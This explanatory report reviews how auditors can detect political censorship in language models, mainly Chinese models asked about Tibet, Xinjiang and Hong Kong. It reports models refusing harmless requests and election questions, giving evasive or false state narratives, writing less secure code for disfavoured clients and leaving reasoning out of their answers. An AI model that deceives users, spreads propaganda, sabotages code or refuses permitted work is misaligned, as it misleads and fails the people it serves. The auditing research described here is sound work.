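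Some evidence suggests that developers train models for a favourable tone. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) concludes that Qwen3 is broadly aligned to give positive information on anything related to China. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, the model's stated rules for questions about China included avoiding "any negative or critical statements", while its rules for questions about the United States, Kenya or Belgium called for neutrality. The model may have invented these rules, but the contrast between countries matches what Lim and Röttger observed in its answers.

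A model can also refuse in one language and write favourably in another. A post by Willison (2024) relays tests in which Qwen 2 refused over 80 per cent less often in Chinese than in English. Some of the replies it gave instead were lectures or nationalist propaganda, so counting only refusals would have made Chinese look less censored.

### Newer models and other languages

Most of the models in Pan and Xu's study date from 2023, but the study's questions are still in use. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reports that the company Interpretic AI tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on them in Chinese in October 2026. Another language model judged 98 of the answers to 113 sensitive questions (87 per cent) to be censored. After Interpretic edited the model's parameters, the number fell to 4. "Censored" is a broader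 category than "refused", so the 87 per cent figure does not show that Qwen is stricter than BaiChuan was. Interpretic also publishes the edited model, so it has an interest in showing a large difference between the two versions. It did not test the questions in English.

In the same month, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* described research in which Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests.

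Two tests of Chinese chatbots found little difference between languages. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* describes one of them, in which the misinformation tracker NewsGuard tested five models on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The models repeated falsehoods or evaded the question 60 per cent of the time in English and 67 per cent in Mandarin, a small gap for a test with only ten claims.

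In the other test, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders gave DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The press freedom group reports that questions in English, French and Japanese produced almost the same refusals and official narratives as questions in Mandarin. Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation". DeepSeek began listing China's Nobel laureates, then deleted the whole answer when it reached the first part of Liu Xiaobo's name. The group gives no scores by language, so small differences may have gone unreported.

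One of its examples can be partly explained without censorship. In July 2025, DeepSeek gave only vague assurances about a scandal in which contaminated food had poisoned hundreds of children with lead. The group attributes this to censorship. But DeepSeek had released V3, the model tested, in December 2024, before the scandal, so without a web search the model could not have had any information about it. Only the reassurances about the Party and government point to political training.

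#### Similar totals, different questions

Similar totals in two languages can hide large differences. Of the 80 questions that Ablove and colleagues put to Chinese chatbots, each service's filters blocked the following numbers in at least one of five attempts:

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
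| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Results differ far more between services than between languages. But the filters that screen questions before the model answers do vary by language. The filters of Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao blocked exactly the same questions in both Chinese scripts and a largely different set in English. In English, Qwen's filter blocked two of the three questions on disputed sovereignty, though the service usually answered both in full in Chinese. An auditor should therefore compare the results question by question. If a filter blocks a question in only one language, that is strong evidence that missing knowledge did not cause the missing answer, since the filter acts before the model tries to answer.

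Censorship may be weaker in languages that matter less to the developer. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* summarises tests of Qwen3 by the public project SpeechMap in 2025. Qwen3 censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese. It also did so in English, but in Finnish only in some cases and less consistently. Reporters Without Borders found no such weakening in French or Japanese, but it tested finished chatbots, whose outer filters may block answers that the model itself would give. SpeechMap's results are for the downloadable models.

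### An ordinary task in which only the region changes

All these tests ask about politics, so a lack of knowledge can always affect the answers. An auditor can avoid this by setting an ordinary task, such as writing a program, and changing only the place or group named in the instructions. A login page for a school in Tibet needs the same password protection as one for a school in Nepal. If a model repeatedly writes less secure code for the Tibetan school, a lack of facts about Tibet is a poor explanation.

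In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the instructions mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* describes a similar test of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, which the company Hirundo published in October 2026. Hirundo repeatedly asked the model for the same web service, with user registration, login and storage of private text, changing only the sentence that named the client. It then ran standard attacks on the finished programs.

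At least one attack succeeded on 70 per cent of the programs written for an American defence contractor and 59 per cent of those for a Chinese one. When the client was a group campaigning for democracy in Hong Kong, almost half of the programs exposed users' private data to anyone with an account. For a neutral client, the share was roughly one in three. The problem remained when the model was told to write secure code, with figures of 74 per cent for the American contractor and 59 per cent for the neutral client. According to Hirundo's statistical tests, all of these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

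These results do not show that anyone intended the model to write worse code, and Hirundo says its study cannot settle the question. Training a model to be wary of democracy activists could have the unplanned side effect of making it less careful when it writes code for them. The type of client may matter as well as the politics. For instance, small campaign groups may appear in training text alongside amateur code, and defence contractors alongside more complicated systems. When Hirundo retrained the model to remove political bias, the three gaps were no longer significant, but in another comparison the model still wrote worse code for the American contractor than for the neutral client. Hirundo interprets this to mean that the effect now depended on the type of organisation rather than the country.

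The choice of task may also exaggerate the effect. Hirundo tried 11 tasks on a small scale and then studied the one with the clearest gap. Some of that gap may have been luck, so an auditor should check for it on tasks chosen in advance. Hirundo also publishes a modified version of Qwen, so it benefits from finding faults in the original.

A regional version of the test could name a Tibetan school, a Nepalese school and a school in a well-documented Chinese province. Including the Nepalese school would help to show whether naming any remote Himalayan place has the same effect, and comparison with a reference model would show whether the effect is specific to one developer. The auditor would need about 290 programs for each school to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference as large as 70 against 59 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Equally good code for all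 three schools would still not rule out suppression, because a model can write secure code for a Tibetan school while withholding facts about Tibet.

### Asking in Tibetan, Uyghur or Mongolian

Results from Mandarin carry over only partly to the minority languages of China, which models read much less well. Wen-Yi, Jo and Mimno (2025), in *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?*, compared six Chinese and four Western open-weight models of early 2025, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of their measures, information parity, compares how well a model predicts the same text in English and in another language:

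Information parity = NLL(English) / NLL(other language)

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is lower when the model predicts the text more easily, so a low parity score means the model handles the other language much less efficiently than English.

The Chinese models did better than the Western ones in Mandarin, but not in Tibetan or other minority languages. Across 18 languages and language varieties, the two groups' average scores had a correlation of 0.93. On a multiple-choice reading test in Tibetan, most models did little better than guessing.

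The researchers also asked the models to name the language of 101 texts in each of four minority languages. Most models recognised at least three-quarters of the Tibetan and Mongolian texts but failed on Uyghur, and all did badly on Kazakh. Meta's Llama 3 did best on Uyghur. Li and colleagues tested larger and newer models in Tibetan and also found no clear advantage for those from Chinese developers.

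Comparing Chinese models with models from other countries is a cleaner test for censorship in Tibetan than in Mandarin, because Chinese models are better at Mandarin, and this advantage may hide part of any censorship. But the comparison is useless for models that already score near chance on harmless questions in Tibetan, since suppression could hardly lower their scores further.

The censorship tests described here used Chinese, English, French, Japanese and Finnish, so any account of Tibetan or Uyghur is partly guesswork. Filters that block different questions in Chinese and English probably depend on the wording in each language, and may miss a Tibetan name nobody added. A restriction trained into the model may also be weaker in Tibetan if the model hardly connects the Tibetan word with the subject it was trained to avoid in Chinese. Both would lead to fewer refusals in Tibetan, but the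 answers could still be poor because the model is weak in the language. An auditor who asked the same question in both languages could then get a refusal in Chinese because of suppression and a confused answer in Tibetan because of the model's poor Tibetan.

It is therefore better to start in Mandarin and English, comparing how Chinese models and reference models answer both political and harmless questions about Tibet. Questions in Tibetan are worth adding for models that can already answer harmless questions about a Tibetan text they are given.

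## Can a model's errors show whether it knows the answer?

Asking a question many times can show that a model knows a fact it usually fails to state. This method rarely explains the failure, and it cannot prove that the model lacks the fact. A model that never learned the date of a protest has to guess, so its answers should vary. A model trained to avoid the subject may repeat the same evasion or falsehood and occasionally give the correct date. However, weak recall and mistakes in the training text can produce similar patterns on harmless subjects.

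### Scattered and systematic errors

A model's answers vary because it selects each word partly at random, favouring more probable words. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, used this variation to investigate why models do worse when a question is not in the source language. They distinguish unbiased errors, which scatter around the answer the model gives in the source language, from biased errors, which centre on a different answer.

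One test question is about the founding year of Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation whose only Wikipedia article is in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the correct year, 1992, when asked in Hindi but is often wrong in Hebrew. Its answers in other languages still cluster around the right year, and in one set they averaged 1991.7, give or take 8.4 years. If the model could not recognise the organisation in Hebrew, its guesses might fall anywhere between ancient times and the present.

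The researchers describe the two kinds of error with a list of scores, z, one for each possible answer:

- **Source language:** P = softmax(α₁ · z)
- **Another language, unbiased error:** P = softmax(α₂ · z), where α₂ is no larger than α₁
- **Another language, biased error:** P = softmax(α₂ · z′), where z′ ranks a different answer first

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and α controls how strongly the model favours its top answer. Suppose the correct year, 1992, scores 4 points above each of 20 other years in Hindi. The model then answers 1992 about 73 per cent of the time. If α is half as large in Hebrew, the lead shrinks to 2 points and the model answers 1992 only 27 per cent of the time. Most of the Hebrew answers are wrong, but 1992 is still the most common answer because each of the other years gets less than 4 per cent.

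Combining several answers therefore helps separate the two kinds of error. As the number of attempts grows, the combined answers in two languages should move closer together if the errors are unbiased and stay apart if they are biased.

Piratla and colleagues asked each question ten times in each language. They converted the replies into numbers that represent their meaning, then measured the distance between the average reply in the source language and the average in the other languages. They compared this with the distance between correct replies, which differ only in wording. The two distances were about the same on roughly 90 per cent of the questions in ECLeKTic, the benchmark of facts with a Wikipedia article in only one language. They checked a few of the remaining questions and found translation mistakes, such as "Rock Cellar" for the Rock Basement festival.

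That 90 per cent is a share of all the questions, including those a model answers correctly in every language, so it does not mean that 90 per cent of errors are scatter. It also measures agreement with the source-language answer rather than with the truth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 60 per cent of the questions correctly in their source language. If a model repeated the same falsehood in every language, this test would find no bias.

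### Reading the pattern of answers

Piratla and colleagues do not study censorship, so applying their test to suppression is an inference. Their two categories also do not correspond to missing data and suppression. Random guesses by a model that lacks the fact would count as biased, because they do not centre on the source-language answer, and so would a falsehood that the model gives in only one language. An auditor therefore has to look at how widely the answers spread as well as where they centre. These invented replies to a question whose correct answer is 1992 show the difference:

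| Ten replies | Likely explanation | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 four times, the rest between 1985 and 1998 | The model holds the fact but recalls it weakly | A good estimate from related facts |
| Ten different years between 1890 and 2015 | The model never learned the fact | The model holds the fact but cannot recall it |
| 1986 ten times | The model learned an error | A falsehood taught in later training |
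| "No such event took place" eight times, 1992 twice | The model holds the fact, and suppression is possible | Training texts that contradict one another |

A model's settings can change the pattern of its errors. With randomness set to zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly dated Kreeda Bharti to 1986 every time, although its ordinary answers centred on the right year. Repeating a question is therefore informative only at a setting that lets the answers vary.

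### False answers on censored subjects

Casademunt and colleagues tested models that their developers had trained to censor. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and Xinjiang. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and the researchers kept the 100 it answered least accurately. They used ten of these to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test. They compiled more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1 mini's replies to those 90 questions and had Gemini 3 Flash check them.

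Two Qwen3 models answered each question ten times. The table gives the results as percentages, with GPT-4.1 mini for comparison:

| | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that contradict at least one fact | 4 | 37 | 45 |
| Replies that refuse | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Facts included in an average reply | 82 | 45 | 14 |
| Facts stated more often than contradicted, over ten replies | 98 | 69 | 26 |

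Qwen3's answers about the Uyghurs were mostly false, but across all 90 questions, fewer than half of the replies contained an outright falsehood, and many of the others were incomplete. Qwen3-32B gave far more of the facts over ten replies than in a typical single reply. Some of that increase is ordinary variation in what a reply covers, since GPT-4.1 mini's figure rose too.

The researchers also used techniques that make a model disclose more without teaching it any of the censored facts. With these techniques, the share of these facts that the smaller model gave over ten replies rose from 26 to as much as 73 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model had already learned many of the facts it had been leaving out.

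The models could also detect many of their own falsehoods. When Qwen3-32B judged its earlier replies as if another model had written them, it marked 81 per cent of the untruthful ones and 8 per cent of the truthful ones as deceptive. The smaller model marked 95 per cent of its untruthful replies and 29 per cent of its truthful ones. The smaller model did worse when the researchers asked it directly whether its last reply had been inaccurate. It answered yes for only 21 per cent of the untruthful replies, but for 52 per cent of the truthful ones.

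Recognising a falsehood is weaker evidence of knowledge than stating the fact. A model could learn that replies written in the style of a government statement are often misleading, and mark them as deceptive without knowing what happened. The researchers also left out replies that were hard to classify, which probably made the task easier.

A larger limitation is that Casademunt and colleagues selected the questions because they produced falsehoods, so the scores cannot show how often Qwen3 gives false answers on these subjects in general. Choosing the least accurate answers could also pick out facts that the model does not know, and the test had no harmless questions to show how common such gaps are. The researchers had asked GPT-5.2 for the best-known aspects of each subject, so most of the facts are probably well documented in English. Even if a model suppresses facts about the Dalai Lama,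 its errors about a county election in Tibet may come from missing data.

### Written reasoning and final answers

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* reports an audit of DeepSeek-R1 that looked for material present in the model's written reasoning but missing from its final answers. The researchers took 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of material censored in China, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each one in February and March 2025. Twelve topics produced an error message or an empty reply. For the others, the researchers counted how many of the topic's keywords appeared in each text:

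Relevance score = keywords in the final answer ÷ keywords in the reasoning × 100

The score was zero for 72 topics, about 11 per cent, because the reasoning contained at least one keyword and the answer contained none. This happened more often with specific events than with general issues. Topics about the legal system, politics and history had the highest rates of suppression, and the audit detected none on technology or the environment.

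These results are good evidence that the answers avoided the topics, but weaker evidence that the model knew much about them. The keywords came from the researchers' own prompts, so the reasoning could contain them just by restating the request. Keyword matching can also miss an answer that discusses the topic in other words. A better test of knowledge is whether the reasoning contains correct details that were not in the question and the answer then leaves them out.

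The comparison group was also small. None of its 20 harmless topics scored zero, but if the true rate of zero scores were 11 per cent there too, a sample of 20 would still contain none about one time in ten. The full range of scores gives firmer support, since scores were significantly lower on sensitive topics.

The researchers then gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated its reply as the answer R1 should have given. In comments on specific events, the word "transparency" appeared in V3's version but not in R1's for 52 topics. But words such as "dimension" and "core" were missing from R1's version even more often, and a censor has no obvious reason to remove them, so differences in style between the two models probably explain part of the result.

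Reasoning models can also reach the right answer and then abandon it when nobody has censored the subject. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models on 791,060 facts from the Arabic Wikipedia, mostly about Arab culture, and found that reasoning models occasionally did this. An auditor should therefore check how often it happens on harmless regional questions before treating it as a sign of suppression.

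### Harmless errors that repeat

Ordinary models often repeat the same mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took questions that Qwen and Llama models had answered wrongly and asked each question 15 more times. They counted an error as self-consistent if every reply had the same meaning as the first. The questions covered science and general trivia, so political censorship is unlikely to have caused the repeated errors.

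Larger models made fewer errors that varied between attempts, but they made self-consistent errors about as often as small models did, or slightly more often. The researchers do not know why, but they suggest that the models may have picked up common misconceptions from the training text or biases from later training.

Regional subjects seem especially prone to such errors because they have so few sources. Suppose only three web pages mention the founding of a Tibetan monastery, and all three copied the date from a guidebook that got it wrong. A model trained on those pages would confidently repeat the wrong date, and its answers would look more consistent than those on a subject where sources disagree. A model could also repeat a false account of a protest because most available texts came from state media.

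Comparing models does not fully solve this problem. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6 per cent of cases. Harmless mistakes therefore usually differ between models too, so a falsehood that a Chinese model repeats and an American one does not is not, by itself, proof of suppression.

The value of a repeated falsehood as evidence depends on how often it occurs without suppression. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

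Odds of suppression afterwards = odds beforehand × (rate with suppression ÷ rate without it)

Suppose an auditor initially gives suppression a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. If a suppressed model repeats a falsehood on half of such questions and an ordinary model does so on 10 per cent, one repeated falsehood multiplies the odds by five and raises the chance to 36 per cent. If ordinary models do so on 30 per cent, the chance rises only to 16 per cent. These rates are invented, but an auditor can estimate the ordinary model's rate by asking harmless questions about the same region. Repeated falsehoods from the same source should count as one piece of evidence.

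#### How weak languages blur the signs

Suppression can also produce varied answers. When asked about a protest ten times, a model may avoid the question with ten different paragraphs on tourism, roads and local food. An auditor who compares only the wording would see that the answers vary but miss that they all avoid the question, so replies need sorting by whether they state, deny or avoid the fact. If the model also writes poor Tibetan, its evasions may be too confused to sort reliably.

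How often a model's answers express ignorance also depends on the language. Among the facts that Aijaz and colleagues classed as unknown to Llama 3.1 8B, the model's answers were "I don't know" or otherwise hedged for 51.5 per cent in Arabic and 5.0 per cent in English. All five models hedged more in Arabic. An auditor who compared Arabic with English only on political questions could mistake this tendency for evasion.

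### Knowledge that surfaces only sometimes

An occasional correct answer may be luck. A model guessing at random among 20 plausible years has a 40 per cent chance of giving the right one at least once in ten attempts. Correct details that are hard to guess, such as the name of an obscure organiser, are much better evidence that the model holds the fact.

A correct answer shows that a model knows a fact, but not that its developer intended to hide it, because models can fail to recall facts they hold. The Google study *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* estimates that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro hold 95 to 98 per cent of a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without step-by-step reasoning, they did not reliably recall 26 to 34 per cent of the set across different questions.

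Facts from little-read pages were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of them, compared with 99.5 per cent of facts from popular pages. It reliably recalled 63 per cent of the stored facts from little-read pages and 85 per cent of those from popular pages. Facts about a minority region are likely to come from little-read pages, so a model that gives them only occasionally may be failing to recall them rather than suppressing them.

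In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found similar results when they gave 16 open models the first word or word fragment of the correct answer to general-knowledge questions. These hints corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors in English, while random fragments made the answers worse. Some of the gain may come from better guessing, since the hint contains part of the answer. Hints improved scores in all seven languages tested, but gains were smallest in Arabic and Russian, where the opening fragment is often a single letter and so carries less information. Little improvement after a hint in Tibetan would not show that the model lacks the fact.

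Step-by-step reasoning may help tell poor recall from suppression. In the Google study, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that reasoning models held but could not recall directly. On the censored subjects in the study by Casademunt and colleagues, Qwen3-32B scored 42 out of 100 for accuracy and completeness with reasoning and 43 without it. The lack of improvement is what one would expect if training, rather than poor recall, kept the facts out of its answers. But the two studies used different models and questions, and a developer can also train a model to avoid a subject in its reasoning. The comparison would be more convincing if one model answered both sensitive and harmless questions about the same region, with and without reasoning.

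### Facts that never surface

A model's failure to produce a fact does not show that the fact is absent from the model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three small open models about 1,700 questions on subjects such as authors and record labels, and collected 1,000 answers to each. For 56 per cent of the questions, every answer was wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list and ranked the answers with a separate program trained to read the model's internal calculations. On 9 per cent of the questions, the program ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it.

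Ten failed attempts at a harmless question about Tibet are therefore weak evidence of missing data. Ten failed attempts at a political question are also weak evidence, because suppression may be strong enough to block every correct answer. Reading a model's internal calculations can help, but outside auditors can do this only if the developer releases the model's parameters.

Even so, many regional facts seem to be missing from open models. Aijaz and colleagues classed a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of a model's eight answers were correct. By this measure, the models did not know 67 to 93 per cent of the facts, depending on the model and the query language. For 91 to 98 per cent of these unknown facts, the correct answer never appeared. The researchers interpret this as missing knowledge, although they accept that a model may store some of the facts in a form it cannot retrieve.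 The Google study's results probably differ because it used stronger models and better-documented facts.

The models also differed in which regional facts they knew. When two models from different developers were compared on Arabic facts, 75 to 91 per cent of the facts that at least one did not know were unknown to both, but only 16 to 61 per cent of the facts that at least one knew were known to both. So if a reference model gives the correct date of a Tibetan protest and the suspected model does not, the two may simply have learned different facts. That explanation is much less plausible if the suspected model does consistently worse across many political questions, with no similar gap on equally obscure harmless ones.

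## Can ordinary safety training produce the same pattern?

Yes, training against hate, extremism or election falsehoods can make a model refuse harmless questions about one region while it answers similar questions about another. The effect can also change with the query language. Both American and Chinese models show this unevenness, so uneven refusals alone are weak evidence of deliberate suppression. An auditor can test whether safety training is causing the refusals by making the same risky request about a second region and asking harmless questions about both.

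### How refusals spread to harmless questions

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. If the name of a region or people appears in those examples mainly alongside terrorism or slurs, the model may learn to react to the name instead of the harm. Training on other dangers can have the same effect. Many Tibetans have set themselves on fire in protest since 2009, so a question about recent Tibetan history could trigger a response the model learned from training meant to prevent suicide.

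Election rules can be even blunter. The simplest way to stop a chatbot from giving false voting information is to block every question that mentions an election, including a voter's question about a county council election.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, measured wrongful refusals by replacing the words that made requests harmful. A request for help making a bomb might become one for help making a kite. Across 60 languages, Google's Gemma 4 31B refused 3 per cent of the harmless versions and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 32 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because human reviewers accepted only 65 per cent of the "harmless" labels they checked. Adding harmless look-alikes to a model's safety training reduced wrongful refusals.

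The effect of language varies between models. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, reports that a small model from Mistral refused 62 per cent of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 refused the fewest overall. *TukaBench* (2026), which covers African languages, reports that models often refused close to half of harmless prompts, possibly in reaction to single alarming words. The models also gave more off-target or incoherent replies in African languages than in English, which an auditor could mistake for evasion.

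Safety training can also have less effect in a low-resource language. According to *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), models refuse harmful requests less often in such languages while still answering harmless ones. A model could therefore refuse a question about Xinjiang in English and answer it in Uyghur even if no one planned the difference.

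Safeguards have affected models' answers about whole regions. In 2023, the GDELT Project's *How LLM Guardrails Often Prove Fatal To Breaking & Major Story News Analysis* reported that major commercial models would not summarise any news about Gaza. OpenAI later relaxed its restrictions. VentureBeat reported that Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, declined to describe the situation in Israel and Palestine but answered the same question about Russia and Ukraine. Scarce data does not explain the difference, because both wars had heavy news coverage, and a general rule about war would have blocked both answers.

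Safety filters can cause the most refusals on questions about well-documented countries. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, researchers asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures. With its default safety filters on, Gemini refused more often than any other Western model, and most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.

### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

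The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares how ten models from six companies treat different governments. The Board reviews Meta's content decisions, and a trust holding money from Meta funds it. In March 2026, the Board asked the models about leaders and institutions in five countries that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that rarely or never do (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

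The Board sent every prompt in English from an Australian internet address, so it did not test whether the user's language or location made a difference. It also switched off the cloud services' optional content filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves.

When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive countries and 14 per cent of those about the permissive ones. The averages hide large differences between models:

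| Model | Refused, permissive countries (%) | Refused, restrictive countries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

#### Speech laws, harm policies or something else

Some replies suggest that the models followed national speech laws. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to criticise the king. But a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes said it could not make protest flyers about any political figure, yet it made all five the Board requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III.

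A policy of protecting users from harm could produce much the same pattern, because protesters face more danger in countries that punish criticism. When models said there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57 per cent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent for permissive governments. Models refused requests to justify or satirise violence, which harm policies plainly cover, at nearly the same rate for both types of government (92 and 94 per cent).

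Taiwan and Turkey fit neither explanation well. Taiwan protects free speech, but Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 per cent of requests for flyers and limericks about it, compared with 47.5 per cent for the other permissive countries. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick made every flyer the Board requested about President Erdoğan. The models may partly be reacting to how contentious a place seems in their training text, but the Board says it cannot determine the cause.

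Its estimate is also imprecise, because each group has only five countries. The odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.8 to 27.

#### What the study means for a regional audit

The Board tested whether models would criticise national authorities, not whether they would state facts about minority regions. Writing a limerick about a king takes little knowledge, so scarce data is a poor explanation for most of the refusals. But a model that refuses to write a flyer may still give the facts. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five flyers about Xi Jinping, but when the Board asked whether to support China's Communist Party, the model's reasoning mentioned human rights abuses in Xinjiang and Tibet.

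The study also shows that an American model is not always a neutral reference. If it and a Chinese model both refuse a request, comparing them may hide suppression in the Chinese model. Auditors therefore need several reference models, including some that rarely refuse.

### Taking the harm out of a political request

Yadav and colleagues tried to separate political refusals from safety refusals by removing anything that might be harmful from the requests. Half of their 3,600 prompts came from tweets that had disappeared from X because of government demands or the platform's own rules. For the other half, a language model took prompts on subjects censored in China and adapted them to six countries, including France, Russia and the United States.

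GPT-4o then extracted the topics of each prompt, and the researchers asked the models only, "Can you answer questions about" those topics? They counted a refusal of this question as censorship, because it asks for nothing harmful. To show how many of the original refusals disappeared, they calculated:

S = 1 − (refusal rate on topic questions ÷ refusal rate on original prompts)

Four of the seven models gave these results, in per cent:

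| Model | Refused the original prompt | Refused the topic question | Refusals that disappeared (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5 | 0.9 | 97 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7 | 4.8 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 37.4 | 7.0 | 81 |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B version) | 25.8 | 11.8 | 54 |

Most refusals disappeared, so they probably depended on how the request was phrased rather than on the topic alone. The DeepSeek model in the table is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek trained further. It refused far more topic questions than Meta's original, which makes DeepSeek's training a likely cause.

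A model's refusal to answer a question about a topic does not prove political censorship. GPT-4o refused more of these questions than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, although Chinese censorship rules apply to Alibaba and not to OpenAI's American service. Some topics, such as terrorist recruitment, may trigger safety training even when the question is this mild. A model's agreement to answer also proves little, since the account it then gives may be false. A specific factual question about the topic would be a better test.

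The method also works poorly with weak models. Llama 3.1 8B appeared to refuse 27 per cent of topic questions, but that rate excludes the 87 per cent of its replies that were irrelevant or nonsensical.

In another experiment, they edited Llama 3.1 8B's internal calculations to remove the concept of politics, and its refusal rate on the original prompts fell from 63 to 15 per cent. This suggests that political content itself had prompted many of the refusals. But the same edit made a separate safety model stop working altogether, so it may remove more than politics.

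### Election questions blocked in some languages

Restrictions on election questions are the clearest example of a safety rule that varies with language. *Chatbots*, a study by the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that Microsoft's Copilot had made factual errors in 30 per cent of its answers to simple election questions. Microsoft and Google made their chatbots refuse such questions after investigations by journalists and researchers and a request for information from the European Commission.

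Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, tested this safeguard during the 2024 election campaigns. They asked Copilot 100 questions twice in each of ten languages. Half the questions were about the European Parliament election and half were about the American presidential election. Copilot refused 93 per cent of the questions about the European election in English but only 23 per cent in Greek. For the American election, refusals ranged from 96 per cent in English to 20 per cent in German.

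The amount of text in each language does not explain this pattern. AI Forensics reports that Copilot refused 80 per cent of the European questions in Polish but only 28 per cent in German, which has far more text online. Someone who tested only English and Greek might have concluded that Microsoft was hiding information from English speakers.

The researchers also compared 20 pairs of questions that differed only in whether they named the European or the American election. Across all ten languages, the refusal rates differed by 2 percentage points. In Dutch, however, Copilot refused 45 per cent of the American questions and 25 per cent of the European ones. That gap is only about four questions in 20, but a further test with different keywords showed a larger gap in the same direction, 74 per cent against 39 per cent.

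Stanusch and colleagues could not tell whether the differences between languages came from a lack of data, a technical oversight or a decision by Microsoft. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* says its research led to more reliable safeguards in German, which suggests an oversight. When Stanusch and colleagues repeated part of the test three months later, refusals had fallen from 90 to 30 per cent in English and from 80 to 28 per cent in Polish.

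#### Incomplete answers in 2026

More recent models may answer election questions but leave out what a voter needs. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six current models in June 2026 on questions about voting in ten American states, with web search on. The models gave complete and accurate answers to 71 per cent of the questions in English and 55 per cent in Spanish. Nearly all the other English answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong rather than refusals. Omissions and vague answers accounted for about 64 per cent of the drop from English to Spanish.

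Safety training is not an obvious cause of these omissions. When tested with misleading claims about elections, the models rejected them about equally often in both languages, 91 per cent of the time in English and 89 per cent in Spanish. Failing to search the web was a more visible problem. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than a tenth were.

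Five of the six models ran through programming interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards of the public apps. AI Forensics found this difference in Gemini in 2024. An auditor investigating what voters see therefore has to test the public app.

### A second region with the same risk

To separate caution about a kind of request from restrictions on a region, an auditor can make the same request about two regions that carry a similar risk. Mindanao, in the southern Philippines, is one possible match for Xinjiang, since it also has a large Muslim minority and a history of separatist violence. The auditor asks for a summary of separatists' grievances in each region, then asks a harmless factual question about each, such as which fruit a well-known town is famous for. These invented refusal rates show what different causes predict:

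| Cause | Grievances, Xinjiang | Grievances, Mindanao | Fruit, Xinjiang | Fruit, Mindanao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution about separatism | 60 | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Caution about places linked to violence | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Restriction on Xinjiang's politics | 60 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Restriction on any mention of Xinjiang | 60 | 10 | 30 | 2 |

If the model refuses harmless questions about Xinjiang and Mindanao equally often, that suggests spillover from safety training. If it refuses more often for Xinjiang, suppression becomes more likely, but spillover can also cause the difference if the safety examples mention Xinjiang more often than Mindanao. No two regions match exactly, so the auditor needs several comparison regions. The questions should be about well-documented facts.

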